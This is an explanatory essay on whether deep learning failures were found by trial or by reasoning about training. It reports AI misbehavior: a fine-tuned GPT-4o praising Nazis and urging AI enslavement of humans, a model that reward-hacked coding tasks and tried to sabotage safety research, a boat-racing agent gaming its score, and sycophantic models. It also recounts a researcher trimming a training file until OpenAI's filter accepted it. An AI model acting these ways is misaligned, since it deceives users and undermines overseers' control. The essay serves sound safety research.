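# Why the line between empirical probing and design understanding is blurry in deep learning

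## What probing and design understanding mean, and why the difference matters

Deep learning is a way of making software by training a large network of simple calculations on examples instead of writing out the rules. It underlies chatbots, image recognition and most of what people now call artificial intelligence. Researchers have compiled a long list of the characteristic ways these systems fail, but they disagree about how those failures were found. Some say researchers tried things and were surprised. Others say researchers had ideas about what training does to a network and used them to decide what to try. A third view is that these are two ends of a scale, with much of the research somewhere in between.

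The difference is of more than historical interest because AI systems now do much of the work of building new AI systems, and humans may come to understand less of that work. Whether that loss would be serious depends partly on what human understanding has been useful for, which might include finding failures.

### How training produces weights that nobody wrote

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Before training starts, people choose an architecture, an objective and the data. The architecture fixes which calculations the network performs and in what order, but not the values of the weights. The objective is a formula that measures how far the network's output is from the output people wanted. The data are the examples used to compute that measure.

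Training usually begins with random weights. A computer runs some examples through the network and calculates the score, which researchers call the loss, L. It then works out how L would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers L. In symbols:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

w stands for all the weights together, ∇L(w) for the list of slopes (one per weight), and η for a small step size. The computer repeats the step many times. People set the step size and everything that goes into L, but nobody picks the final value of any weight. A language model typically goes through several rounds of this with different objectives. In the first round, it is trained to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. Later rounds reward answers that people or other models rate highly.

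Training produces a working system whose behavior appears nowhere in the code that people wrote. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote Judge, Nitzberg and Russell, who write that the behavior is "neither expressed intentionally by designers in software program code nor legible (yet)" from the code and the weights.

### Four things a person can understand

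"Design understanding" can mean knowledge of the architecture, the objective, the training data, or the learned mechanism, which is the computation that training produced in the weights. People chose the architecture, objective and data, so in principle they can look them up. No one chose the learned mechanism, so researchers have to discover it, and they have not done so for most of what large networks do.

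Suppose a delivery company trains a network to sort photographs of parcels into damaged and intact. Maria, who tests it, knows that it has a standard image architecture and that the objective penalizes wrong labels. She also has the training data, 40,000 photographs from two depots, and the accompanying notes. According to the notes, most of the damaged parcels came from one depot, which has yellowish lamps and an overhead camera, while the other depot's camera stands to the side. The trained network might respond to torn cardboard, but it might also respond to yellow light or the camera angle, since either would have earned a fairly good score in training. Maria understands the architecture, the objective and the data, but she cannot determine from them which mechanism the network learned.

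So she photographs some intact parcels in white light, tints copies of the pictures yellow, and runs both sets through the network. It labels the originals intact and nearly all of the yellow copies damaged.

Maria ran a probe, a test in which someone gives a system an input, changes the system, or retrains it, and then looks at what happens. (Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of networks, also use "probe" to mean something different, a small classifier that they attach to a network's internal activity.) She found a failure mode, which is a repeatable way in which a trained system behaves wrongly, not a single error such as one mislabeled box. Her probing would have been undirected if she had fed in parcels at random, or run the checklist she runs on every product, with no hypothesis about where this network would fail.

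It is hard to say whether she found the failure by probing or by understanding the design. The tinted photographs revealed it, but she tinted them because of the depot notes. Classifying her discovery as one or the other requires deciding which of those facts counts, and that would be no easier if she had run an exploratory experiment, varying one thing after another to see what mattered. She has also learned little about the mechanism, since she knows that color affects the label but not how the weights compute it or what else they respond to.

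### What a tester can reach

Maria needed only black-box access, meaning she could send photographs in and read labels out. With white-box access, a tester can also read the weights and the network's internal activity. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes the ability to retrain the model in white-box access. It also defines a grey-box level between the two, where a tester sees some internal quantities, such as the probabilities a model assigns to possible outputs.

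Definitions of white-box access vary. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes the training data, the training configuration and the pipeline that produced the model. Charnock and colleagues treat such information separately from access to the model's internals, a distinction that is more useful for asking how failures came to light. Maria, for example, had black-box access and knew the data very well. An engineer might have all of a model's weights without knowing what they compute. A tester can probe with either black-box or white-box access, and neither provides understanding by itself.

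Access affects the historical record. Charnock and colleagues report that AI companies often restrict outside evaluators to black-box access and give them days rather than weeks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise describes black-box access as typical of most third-party evaluations. Evaluators who can only send inputs will make all their discoveries that way, so this alone is not evidence that examining the model's internals or training data would have added nothing.

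### Why the question has become pressing

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on the use of AI in AI research. According to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), participants worried that humans would become less able to understand and control the research, and that faster progress would leave them less time to notice and respond to problems.

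In the most dramatic scenario in the workshop report by Toner and colleagues, called "explosion", AI systems at first take over a small part of the research and speed it up by perhaps 20%. As their share grows, the speed-up reaches tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold, with each improvement helping to clear the obstacles to the next. Human involvement in the research, and human understanding of it, "drops toward zero". The report also describes other scenarios. In a "fizzle", automation spreads but capabilities level off early. Alternatively, tasks that AI cannot do may slow overall progress and keep people closely involved, or progress may keep requiring new kinds of human contribution. The participants did not agree on which scenario was likely, and Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the question in advance. The fizzle deserves more attention than it gets,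 because machines do more and more of the research there too, so human understanding could shrink even without an explosion.

The reported figures have risen quickly since the workshop. In March, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cited a figure of 50% for the share of new code at Google that AI generates. By October, Bodkin and colleagues could cite reports of 75% or more from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They also give Anthropic's estimate that, as of August 2026, its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects course and approves the result. They point out that a person can supervise, correct and approve without understanding the work, and they quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".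 In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of AI research and development with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more.

Understanding need not fall, though. Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, and they list factors that could weaken or strengthen it. Researchers who no longer write code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors, and companies may employ fewer researchers. But AI researchers leave extensive logs, AI tools can help people read them, and staff freed from routine work by automation could spend that time on oversight. Programmers who moved from assembly language to higher-level languages gave up some detail but could then write more complex programs that still did roughly what they intended.

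The difference also matters because automation puts some kinds of understanding at more risk than others. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors question AI developers about their own work, without AI assistance, and that development stop where nobody responsible can explain it. They ask for deep understanding of architecture, implementation and process, but only the limited understanding that prevails in the industry for model internals and the root causes of model behavior. That lower standard is realistic, and humans have little knowledge of learned mechanisms to lose. The knowledge that automation could take away is mostly of how people built the system and what they trained it on, like what Maria read in the depot notes. The remark "We never understood these systems anyway" is fair for mechanisms but overlooks what people know about architecture, objectives and data.

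### The skeptical claim and its three parts

One reply to the worry is that the loss would not matter much. People found deep learning's failure modes by probing and not by design understanding, so losing human understanding would cost little in finding new ones. Call this the skeptical claim. No prominent author seems to defend the whole of it in print, and it is best treated as an argument that belongs to nobody in particular. It has three parts:

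1. The historical premise: people found the known failure modes by probing, not by understanding the design.
2. The causal premise: their understanding did not help. Without it they would have found the same failures about as soon.
3. The conclusion: a future with less human understanding would be about as good at finding new failures.

The historical premise has the most published support, at least for learned mechanisms. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), by a safety researcher who posts as Charbel-Raphaël, argues that interpretability mostly arrives after a discovery. For example, researchers observed grokking, in which a network that has long since memorized its training examples abruptly begins to get new ones right, before they looked inside the network to explain it. The post also argues that if DeepMind announced tomorrow that it had caught a model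 deceiving people, the discovery would more likely have come from ordinary prompting than from interpretability. But it allows that interpretability tools might help testers find more problems than test sets and adversaries can alone, and in a later review Charbel-Raphaël said some of the post's claims were by then incorrect and was more hopeful about the field. The post doesn't argue against understanding in general. It treats careful thought about the training setup as possibly more important than interpretability, and someone can value knowledge of objectives and data while doubting the value of studying mechanisms.

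Even if the historical premise is true of every failure on the list, the causal premise could still be false, as Maria's case shows. A log of her work would accurately record that she found the fault by tinting photographs, but without the depot notes she might never have tinted one. Almost any discovery of a failure ends in a test, because until someone runs the system there is only a suspicion. A list of the final steps will therefore make it look as if probing alone found the failures, whatever came before. Understanding can also find a failure and make almost no difference, as when a researcher correctly predicts a failure from the objective a week before a routine check would have found it. To learn whether understanding helps, one has to compare searchers who have it with searchers who lack it, for instance on models with planted flaws, which are faults that experimenters build in on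 purpose.

Shen (2022) makes a similar argument about trust. *Trust in AI* holds that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for people to trust an AI system, while black-box interaction is both. That may be right, but it doesn't affect the causal premise, since people can come to trust a system through long use without finding its flaws.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion still depends on the assumption that future failures will resemble past ones. Some writers accept much of the history and draw the opposite lesson from it. *Nobody Knows How to Reliably Test for AI Safety* observes that nobody predicted the threats that Microsoft's chatbot Sydney made to users, and that watching behavior is the only safety test available. The skeptic finds this reassuring because watching did reveal the threats. The essay treats it as a serious problem because every test covers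 particular conditions, and the system will later meet others. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* concedes that the fastest route to more powerful AI probably reveals little about how the systems work, but still calls the prospects for aligning smarter-than-human AI "quite dim" without a science of artificial minds.

*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) considers the objection that science often loses understanding and manages anyway. Few physicists, for example, can derive the results their instruments rely on. The paper replies that past losses were usually transfers. When physicists stopped doing a task, toolmakers or other specialists still understood it, and anyone with doubts could ask them. But AI can take over a task and leave no human who understands it. If that is right, the record of past failures comes entirely from a period when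 somebody could usually explain how a system had been put together, so it cannot show what happens when no human understands the system.

The conclusion might also be true even if both premises are false. Perhaps design understanding has always been essential to finding failures, and AI systems will come to have it in place of people. Maria's successor would be a program that reads the depot notes, tints the photographs and reports the result. Human understanding could then shrink considerably while more failures were found. The people who receive the report would then have the difficult job of judging whether the program had looked in the right places, which would require knowing something about the depots.

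## The view that failures were found by trial and surprise

The view that failures were found by trial and surprise is most convincing when the people who discovered a failure say it surprised them. Researchers say this about adversarial examples (images with tiny changes that cause a network to label them differently) and glitch tokens (odd pieces of text that make a language model behave bizarrely). The best documented case is more recent and began when researchers tried to teach a chatbot to write bad code.

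### How insecure code produced a broadly misaligned model

In February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, by training it a little further on a specialized dataset of only 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asks for simple code, such as a function that copies a file, and the assistant writes code with a security hole without mentioning the hole. Nothing in the data refers to misalignment or to anything other than code.

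The fine-tuned model wrote vulnerable code more than 80% of the time on new requests, as intended. It also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. It wrote that AIs should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice to people who said they were bored, and named leading Nazis as dinner guests. On eight selected questions it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Owain Evans, who leads the group, explained on the podcast AXRP (2025) that the rate was about 6% on a broader set of questions the team had fixed in advance. The 6% is the better guide to how often the model misbehaved, since the eight questions tended to bring the behavior out.

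The team then trained comparison models to find out which feature of the data was responsible.

| What the model was trained on | Misaligned answers to the eight questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with the holes undisclosed | 20% |
| The same requests, answered with secure code | Almost none |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it for a computer security class | Almost none |
| Answers that comply with harmful requests (a "jailbroken" model) | Almost none |

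The third row is the most informative because the assistant's replies are identical to those in the first row and only the user's request differs. Insecure code alone therefore does not produce the effect, and it seems to matter that the assistant is deceiving someone. The jailbroken model readily helped with harmful requests, most of which the insecure-code model still refused, but it did not volunteer hostile opinions. Betley and colleagues repeated the insecure-code training ten times and each comparison six times, so a single unusual training run can't explain the difference.

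Later work made the effect look less like a quirk of one model. Evans (2025) reported in an April talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, that the newer GPT-4.1 showed it more strongly. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) reported in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in *Nature*, that some models gave misaligned responses in as many as 50% of cases. Researchers at Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks, in a setting close to the company's real training, then misbehaved much more widely and tried to sabotage safety research.

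### Who expected it

It seems almost nobody predicted this kind of generalization. In a 2026 interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, Evans said he knew of no theoretical model or conceptual argument that had predicted it. He had said earlier on AXRP that nobody noticed the effect before November 2024, although the original GPT-4 might well have shown it and the experiment was not hard to do. Many capable people had been thinking about misalignment for years by then, but their theories had not led them to it.

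People often find a result obvious once they have heard it, so the team ran a survey before publishing. Researchers who did not know the outcome judged how surprising they would find each item on a long list of possible results that included the real ones. They rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the references to Hitler and the hostility to humans.

This is better evidence than recollections collected afterward, but Evans calls it "a little survey", and it had no comparison group of people without expertise. It can therefore show only that expertise wasn't enough, not that it was useless. Respondents also judged results that someone else had already thought of. Their surprise is more telling because they only had to recognize the outcome as plausible, but the survey doesn't show whether any of them would have thought to run the experiment.

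Comments under the announcement post, *Emergent Misalignment*, show that a few people had a rough idea of the direction of the result but not of its extent. A colleague of the team wrote that researchers expect fine-tuning to generalize somewhat, but not this far. One reader had suspected that malice could spread beyond its training examples if good behavior can, but still did not expect Nazi sympathies.

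Even after the result was known, informed predictions about it could be wrong. One commenter reasoned that safety training had taught the model a general notion of being "helpful, harmless and honest", which the insecure code then reversed. The commenter therefore predicted a stronger effect in models with more safety training. Two months later, Evans reported that base models, which have had no such training, showed the same effect and were more misaligned than the trained assistants when the team tested both the same way.

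Evans's explanation is that fine-tuning raises the probability of malicious code, and that one way to do this is to make the assistant's whole character more malicious. Since every example shows bad behavior, nothing in the data counteracts this. The explanation fits the controls fairly well, but Evans proposed it after the experiments and does not regard it as complete.

### How the team came upon it

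In late 2024 the group was finishing a different paper, *Tell Me About Yourself*, on whether a fine-tuned model can describe what it has learned to do. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the researchers had trained models to make risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of $100 over a certain $50. The models then described themselves as bold and risk-seeking, although no such words appeared in the training data. The team wanted another example of this self-knowledge, and Evans suggested insecure code. Anthropic researchers had already produced a dataset of it for *Sleeper Agents*, an earlier study of models that hide bad behavior until a trigger appears.

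In *Finding Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, who ran the experiment, recounts that OpenAI's automatic checks then rejected the training file. Betley deleted examples that looked suspicious, including some with variable names like "evil_payload", and had GPT-4o rate how suspicious the rest would look to a layperson. He then searched for the cutoff that kept the most examples while still getting the file accepted.

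The resulting model rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100. When Betley asked how aligned it was with human values, it gave itself 40 out of 100, according to Quanta Magazine. The original model had rated itself much higher. Anna Sztyber-Betley, a computer scientist and co-author, suggested testing whether the model really was misaligned by asking it for a napalm recipe, but it refused. The researchers then tried open-ended questions, and after several attempts, one about humans and AIs produced a plainly hostile answer.

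The two first-hand accounts differ a little on why the team asked a code-writing model about human values. Evans told AXRP that it was another question about self-awareness and that the team was curious. Betley writes that he doesn't know why he asked, since the experiment was about code. His account of the motive should probably count for more because he typed the question. The later questions were clearly meant to check whether the model's negative self-assessment was accurate.

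Betley thinks the team was very lucky, and lists ways they could have missed the discovery. They could have published the first paper without extra experiments. He could have given up when OpenAI rejected the file. A stricter filter would have left him with fewer examples, and with only 2,000 the effect is very weak. The published version of the question about humans and AIs gets a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time. At that rate, someone who asks it ten times has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of seeing even one. Betley doesn't remember the exact wording he used, but he is sure he did not ask the question a hundred times.

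All this is good evidence for the trial-and-surprise view. Evans says that the team found the effect "in a way by accident" and that no theory led them to look for it.

A critic of the view can accept all that and still object that the experiment was far from random. The team had a hypothesis, that models can report on their own learned behavior, and several earlier results supported it. They knew exactly what was in the fine-tuning data and why it was bad, but they had almost no design understanding of the mechanism the model had learned. When the model called itself misaligned, they took the answer seriously because previous models had described themselves accurately. A tester without that background might have dismissed the 40 out of 100 as noise. The hypothesis and their knowledge of the data led them to ask the right model roughly the right questions, though the finding also depended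 partly on luck.

### Other surprises

The boat-racing agent is older and simpler. In December 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, described a program they had trained to play the boat-racing video game *CoastRunners*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens those that earn reward. The reward was the game's score, which players earn by hitting targets along the course, not directly by finishing. The researchers assumed that an agent that scored well would also race well. Instead the agent found a lagoon where it could keep circling and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more on average than human players.

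The researchers had included the game in a set of tests for measuring progress on racing games, so they were not looking for this failure. But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei and others had published six months earlier, had already described the general problem of "reward hacking", where a system collects its reward in a way the designer did not intend. The surprise was that this game had such a loophole and that the agent found it. Anyone who had studied the scoring rule with reward hacking in mind might have foreseen a problem, though probably not the agent's specific behavior in the lagoon.

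Evans's group made at least one other discovery by accident. They fine-tuned models to name birds using 19th-century names that are now out of use. After about 200 examples, some models began to behave as if it were still that century, naming the telegraph as a recent invention and expressing period views about women. Evans told 80,000 Hours that the team found this while trying to make sense of other strange findings. The effect is unreliable and appears in only some models.

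In 2025, Cloud and colleagues, including Evans, reported a still stranger result called subliminal learning. They gave one model, the teacher, a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequences detectably related to owls and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student came to prefer owls too, choosing them in about 60% of its answers. This worked well only if both models derived from the same original model. This suggests that the numbers contain no hidden message about owls, because a different company's model would presumably have learned the same associations and picked it up.

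Evans's account of subliminal learning covers the effect and its conditions but not how the team came to look for it, so it is evidence that the result was strange but little evidence of how the team searched. The search was not necessarily blind, since the setup resembles a test in the emergent misalignment paper, in which a model instructed to be evil wrote numbers such as 666 and a second model became misaligned after training on them. Cloud and colleagues also proved that, when a student and teacher start from the same weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, even if the outputs have nothing to do with the trait in question. A theorist could have derived that from the training procedure years earlier, so a failure can surprise everyone even when people already have the design understanding needed to predict it.

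### How well experts predict experiments

These cases were selected because they were surprising, so they can't show how often researchers' expectations fail. A broader criticism is that deep learning as a whole runs on trial and error. The best-known statement of it is a talk that Ali Rahimi, then a researcher at Google, gave while accepting an award at the field's main conference in December 2017. Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy, meaning that its methods often worked, as some of the alchemists' did, but practitioners could not explain why and passed on tricks that broke for reasons they didn't understand. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong, and argued that engineers often build things before anyone has a theory of them, as they did with the steam engine before thermodynamics. LeCun was defending this way of working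 more than denying that the field works this way, and neither man was talking mainly about how people find failures.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) later measured directly how well experts predict which research ideas will work, in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing ideas from published papers, such as two methods of jailbreaking a model, and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing judged 45 pairs on topics they knew, with five people to a pair and about nine minutes spent on each judgment. The majority was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, when coin flips would get about half. Taking only the best performer on each topic raised the score to 60%, but that overstates the experts' ability, because the study picked those people by their results on the same questions.

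The result is striking, but it is weak evidence that knowledge doesn't help people predict outcomes. With 45 pairs, a score of 48.9% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 35% to 63%. The pairs were also harder than average. A language model that Wen and colleagues had fine-tuned on 6,000 past comparisons scored 77% on the full test set of 1,585 pairs but only 64.4% on these. The task was to predict which of two published methods would perform better, often when both ideas looked promising and the difference was small. Predicting where a system will fail may be easier or harder.

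The fine-tuned model's success matters more to the argument than the experts' poor performance. The model did little better than chance before fine-tuning, but afterward it could predict the outcomes of papers published after its training data ended. The descriptions of the ideas, together with knowledge of past research, therefore contained information about the results that the experts hadn't managed to extract in nine minutes. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, gained much less from the same training, and Wen and colleagues suspect that its outdated knowledge of AI research was part of the reason. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a later study of the same kind, also found that small models trained for the task could match or beat much larger ones.

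*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses the question of failures most directly. Forecasters receive a description of a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a failure mode such as sycophancy, which is flattering users at the expense of the truth. Before any training, they estimate how likely the failure is to increase noticeably. The benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes. The main measure is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case where the failure appeared than to a random case where it did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

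Leading language models, asked directly, scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that forecast their own behavior did worse than chance. But a system that Chen and colleagues built for the task reached 0.80 on stronger models and new datasets that it had not seen. It estimates the probability p with a simple formula:

p = σ(w₀ + w₁α + w₂γ + w₃B + w₄b)

Here α is how often this failure appeared in earlier training runs, γ is how coherently the data pushes toward it, B is how strongly the data pushes toward any kind of misbehavior, and b is how often the model misbehaved before training. An AI auditor estimates γ and B by reading the dataset. The weights w come from past cases, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1.

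The formula relies almost entirely on B, which Chen and colleagues included because research on emergent misalignment had shown that a bad dataset can shift a model's whole character. Within about eighteen months, an accidental finding had become background knowledge that helps predict failures from training data. Evans, too, told 80,000 Hours that researchers are probably getting better at prediction, although the models are also becoming more capable of surprising them.

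The skeptic can fairly point out that this system learned from the outcomes of many training runs, which is organized trial and error. It also measures failures with multiple-choice questions, which only roughly approximate behavior in conversation, and it can only assess failure modes that someone has already listed. In 2024, nobody would have used it to check whether training a model on flawed Python code would lead the model to praise Hitler.

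### An unpredicted result and an unguided test

The surveys, interviews and forecasting studies all support the claim that nobody predicted the result. The skeptical view depends on a stronger claim, that no understanding guided the test. People can easily confuse the two because both sound like "they didn't know what they were doing".

Suppose Maria, after tinting her parcel photographs yellow, makes a blue set for comparison. She expects the blue tint to have no effect, but the network labels nearly all the blue parcels damaged. A survey might well show that her colleagues would have been wrong too. Yet she was testing colors only because she had read about the lamps in the depot notes. People can be bad at predicting a test's result and still be reasonably good at choosing what to test, because choosing requires only a reason to think that something interesting might happen.

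Surprise depends on some understanding. Betley noticed the low alignment score because he had an idea of what a normal score looked like, and he credits the discovery partly to noticing that he was confused. But such expectations weren't strictly necessary, since a program that compares every answer before and after fine-tuning would have flagged the same drop.

The skeptic's better reply is that the researchers in these cases needed little knowledge to guide them. Betley's team needed to know that the training file contained bad code and that fine-tuned models can often describe themselves. Neither fact required a deep theory of neural networks, and an AI system that had read the file and the earlier experiments could have known both.

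## The view that hypotheses about training directed the testing

On the opposite view, researchers often chose their tests by reasoning about what training does to a network. The evidence for this view is uneven. In the strongest example, researchers predicted a specific weakness from the training objective and then tested for it. In some of the other well-known cases, they found the failure first and used their knowledge of training to explain it later.

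### Improbable answers

Next-word prediction, or autoregression, takes up most of a language model's training. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that testers should start from this fact. Testers often start from human abilities instead and give models school exams or reasoning puzzles, which can miss weaknesses that people don't share. Biologists use what an animal has to do to survive to predict its abilities. For example, some birds bury seeds and dig them up months later, so biologists would expect them to remember places well. In experiments, these birds do better than related birds that rely less on stored seeds.

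The derivation begins with what a language model has to do, which is to find the most probable output for a given input. By Bayes' rule,

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well the output fits the input. The second measures how common the output is as text, whatever the input. If a task has only one right answer, the second factor should make no difference, because the first is zero for every wrong answer. But a network learns the first factor from examples and never estimates it perfectly, so some wrong answers get slightly more than zero. The network can then output a wrong answer because it is more common as text than the right one.

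Shift ciphers illustrate this. They replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Rot-13 shifts letters by 13 places, so "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". Suppose a model has to decode a sentence that ends "a bridge of their bjy". Based on its imperfect grasp of the cipher alone, the model favors "owl" by 90 to 1, but "own" is 1,000 times more common in that position. Combining the two gives odds of about 11 to 1 for "own", so the model would probably choose the wrong word. These odds are invented, but GPT-4 did make this mistake.

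McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that models would do worse when the right answer was an improbable string of words, even on tasks where probability should be irrelevant. They also predicted worse results on tasks that are rare in internet text, since a model has seen fewer examples of them. They expected the probability of the input to matter less than that of the output, because networks usually cope with new inputs that resemble those they were trained on.

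They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of which a simple procedure can solve. For several of the tasks they used 100 ordinary sentences from a news site, a second set in which unlikely words of the same length replaced some of the originals, and a third set in which they also shuffled the words. GPT-4 did much worse on most tasks when the answer was improbable:

| Task | Accuracy, probable answer | Accuracy, improbable answer |
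|---|---|---|
| Decode a rot-13 message | 51% | 13% |
| Put a reversed sentence back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Join the first letters of seven words into a common or a rare word | 76% | 67% |

The rarity of the task mattered at least as much. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of one letter and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two. All three ciphers need the same procedure, so difficulty can't explain the gap. Hardly anyone uses a shift of two, whereas one is the obvious choice for explaining the idea and Julius Caesar used three. GPT-4 also sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order, but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order. The gap nearly disappeared for lists of numbers, with 82% correct in ascending order and 80% in descending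 order, which people write about with similar frequency.

The hypothesis even predicted which mistakes the models would make. The researchers replaced one word of a normal sentence with an implausible word spelled almost the same way, then encoded the sentence in rot-13. When decoding it, both models gave the normal sentence more often than the altered one, changing "collaborate with otters" to "collaborate with others". With a rarer cipher, GPT-4 replaced a sentence about a doctor of humanities with the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. A different approach had already revealed part of this pattern. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, had found models that corrected typos when asked to repeat them.

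This is the strongest case for the view. Researchers could devise the test without looking inside the models or even running them. McCoy and colleagues describe this approach as analyzing the factory that made the box instead of the box. They also argue that a standard test would probably have missed the effect. A tester checking whether a model can decode rot-13 would encode many natural sentences, which are rarely improbable. A careful tester might add punctuation, or letters that wrap around from Z to A, but would have no obvious reason to check whether accuracy depends on how likely the sentence is.

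The hypothesis left some results unexplained. GPT-4 did better with shifts of one and three than with thirteen, although thirteen is by far the most common in the web text the researchers searched. The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), added tests of Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0, and Claude 3 could decode some rare shifts well. It also acknowledges that other objectives might produce the same effects, since any system that models text would probably be sensitive to the probability of word sequences. So the experiments show that knowing the objective led to a good test, but they don't show that next-word prediction in particular caused the failure.

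The later test on a reasoning model is a fair check, because a different training objective might have removed the problem. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested an early version of OpenAI's o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. It did much better overall, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The gap between common and rare tasks mostly closed. For example, o1 formed acronyms from first letters 100% of the time and from second letters 99.9% of the time, compared with 76% and 3% for GPT-4. Some of the gap returned on harder versions of the tasks. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted better into alphabetical than into reverse order. It also wrote more hidden reasoning for improbable answers.

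Those figures are two years old, and reasoning models have improved enormously since. *CipherBank* (2025), which tested models on a set of decryption problems, found that all of them often got names wrong on two of the ciphers. That fits the prediction, because names are hard to guess from the words around them, but the evidence is indirect, and newer models have surpassed the ones tested. The original prediction was only that some answers are harder than others, so a model can become very good at ciphers without refuting it. It is not yet clear whether the effect persists in today's strongest models.

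### Approval and sycophancy

Sycophancy also looks like a failure that people predicted from the training objective. The later rounds of a chat assistant's training reward answers that people approve of, which are not always the true ones.

In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Cotra (2021) compares people who train a powerful model to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can judge applicants only by how they behave in interviews and trials, and may well choose a "Sycophant", who does whatever pleases the child in the short term. People training a model face a similar risk because they reward behavior that looks good to them. Cotra imagines a financial adviser model that steers customers into Ponzi schemes because the apparent returns win approval.

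Measurements followed in 2022, when Ethan Perez and colleagues found that large language models tended to agree with opinions users had expressed. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) then found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. They also examined the data behind the supposed cause and found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Preference models learn to predict human ratings and are used in place of them during training. Both people and these models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

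The sycophancy case is weaker evidence than the ciphers that theory directed the search. Cotra was worried about models that lie, hide bad news and tamper with cameras, which is very different from agreeing with someone's politics. Sycophancy is also easy to notice in ordinary use. The order of publication shows that the worry came first, but not that anyone needed it to run the tests.

The predicted cause was also only partly right. Perez and colleagues had found that models agreed with users before any training on approval, and that this training neither added to the habit nor removed it. Later studies disagreed about when it arises. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, trace part of the disagreement to the usual measure, which is how often a model changes its answer. That mixes up how strongly a suggestion influences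 the model with how firmly the model held its answer to begin with. They separate the two:

gap = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 80% and the suggested wrong answer 10%, a gap of about 2.1. A push of 1.5 won't change its answer, but it would change the answer of a model that started at 60% and 20%, where the gap is only 1.1. Someone who counted changed answers would call the second model more sycophantic, even though the suggestion influenced both equally.

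Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training on four sets of multiple-choice questions and found two separate behaviors. The first is deferring to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model already did this and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. The second is giving in when a user objects to an answer. Base models largely kept their answers, while every version with later training gave in more often. When the objection named an alternative, most of these later versions abandoned firmly held answers about as readily as loosely held ones.

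Training on approval can't explain the first behavior, and it may not fully explain the second. Two of the model families included versions trained on example answers but not yet on preferences, and those versions gave in too, though the examples may have come from other models that had learned from approval. The hypothesis led to the discovery of a real failure but did not fully explain its cause. These models are small and date from 2024, so they are weak evidence of how easily today's leading assistants give in, but researchers are still working out the causes of a failure that people expected five years ago.

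### Facts learned in one direction

The reversal curse is a popular example of a failure that follows from the training data. A model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer a question that gives B and asks for A. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 correctly named celebrities' parents 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the famous child only 33% of the time.

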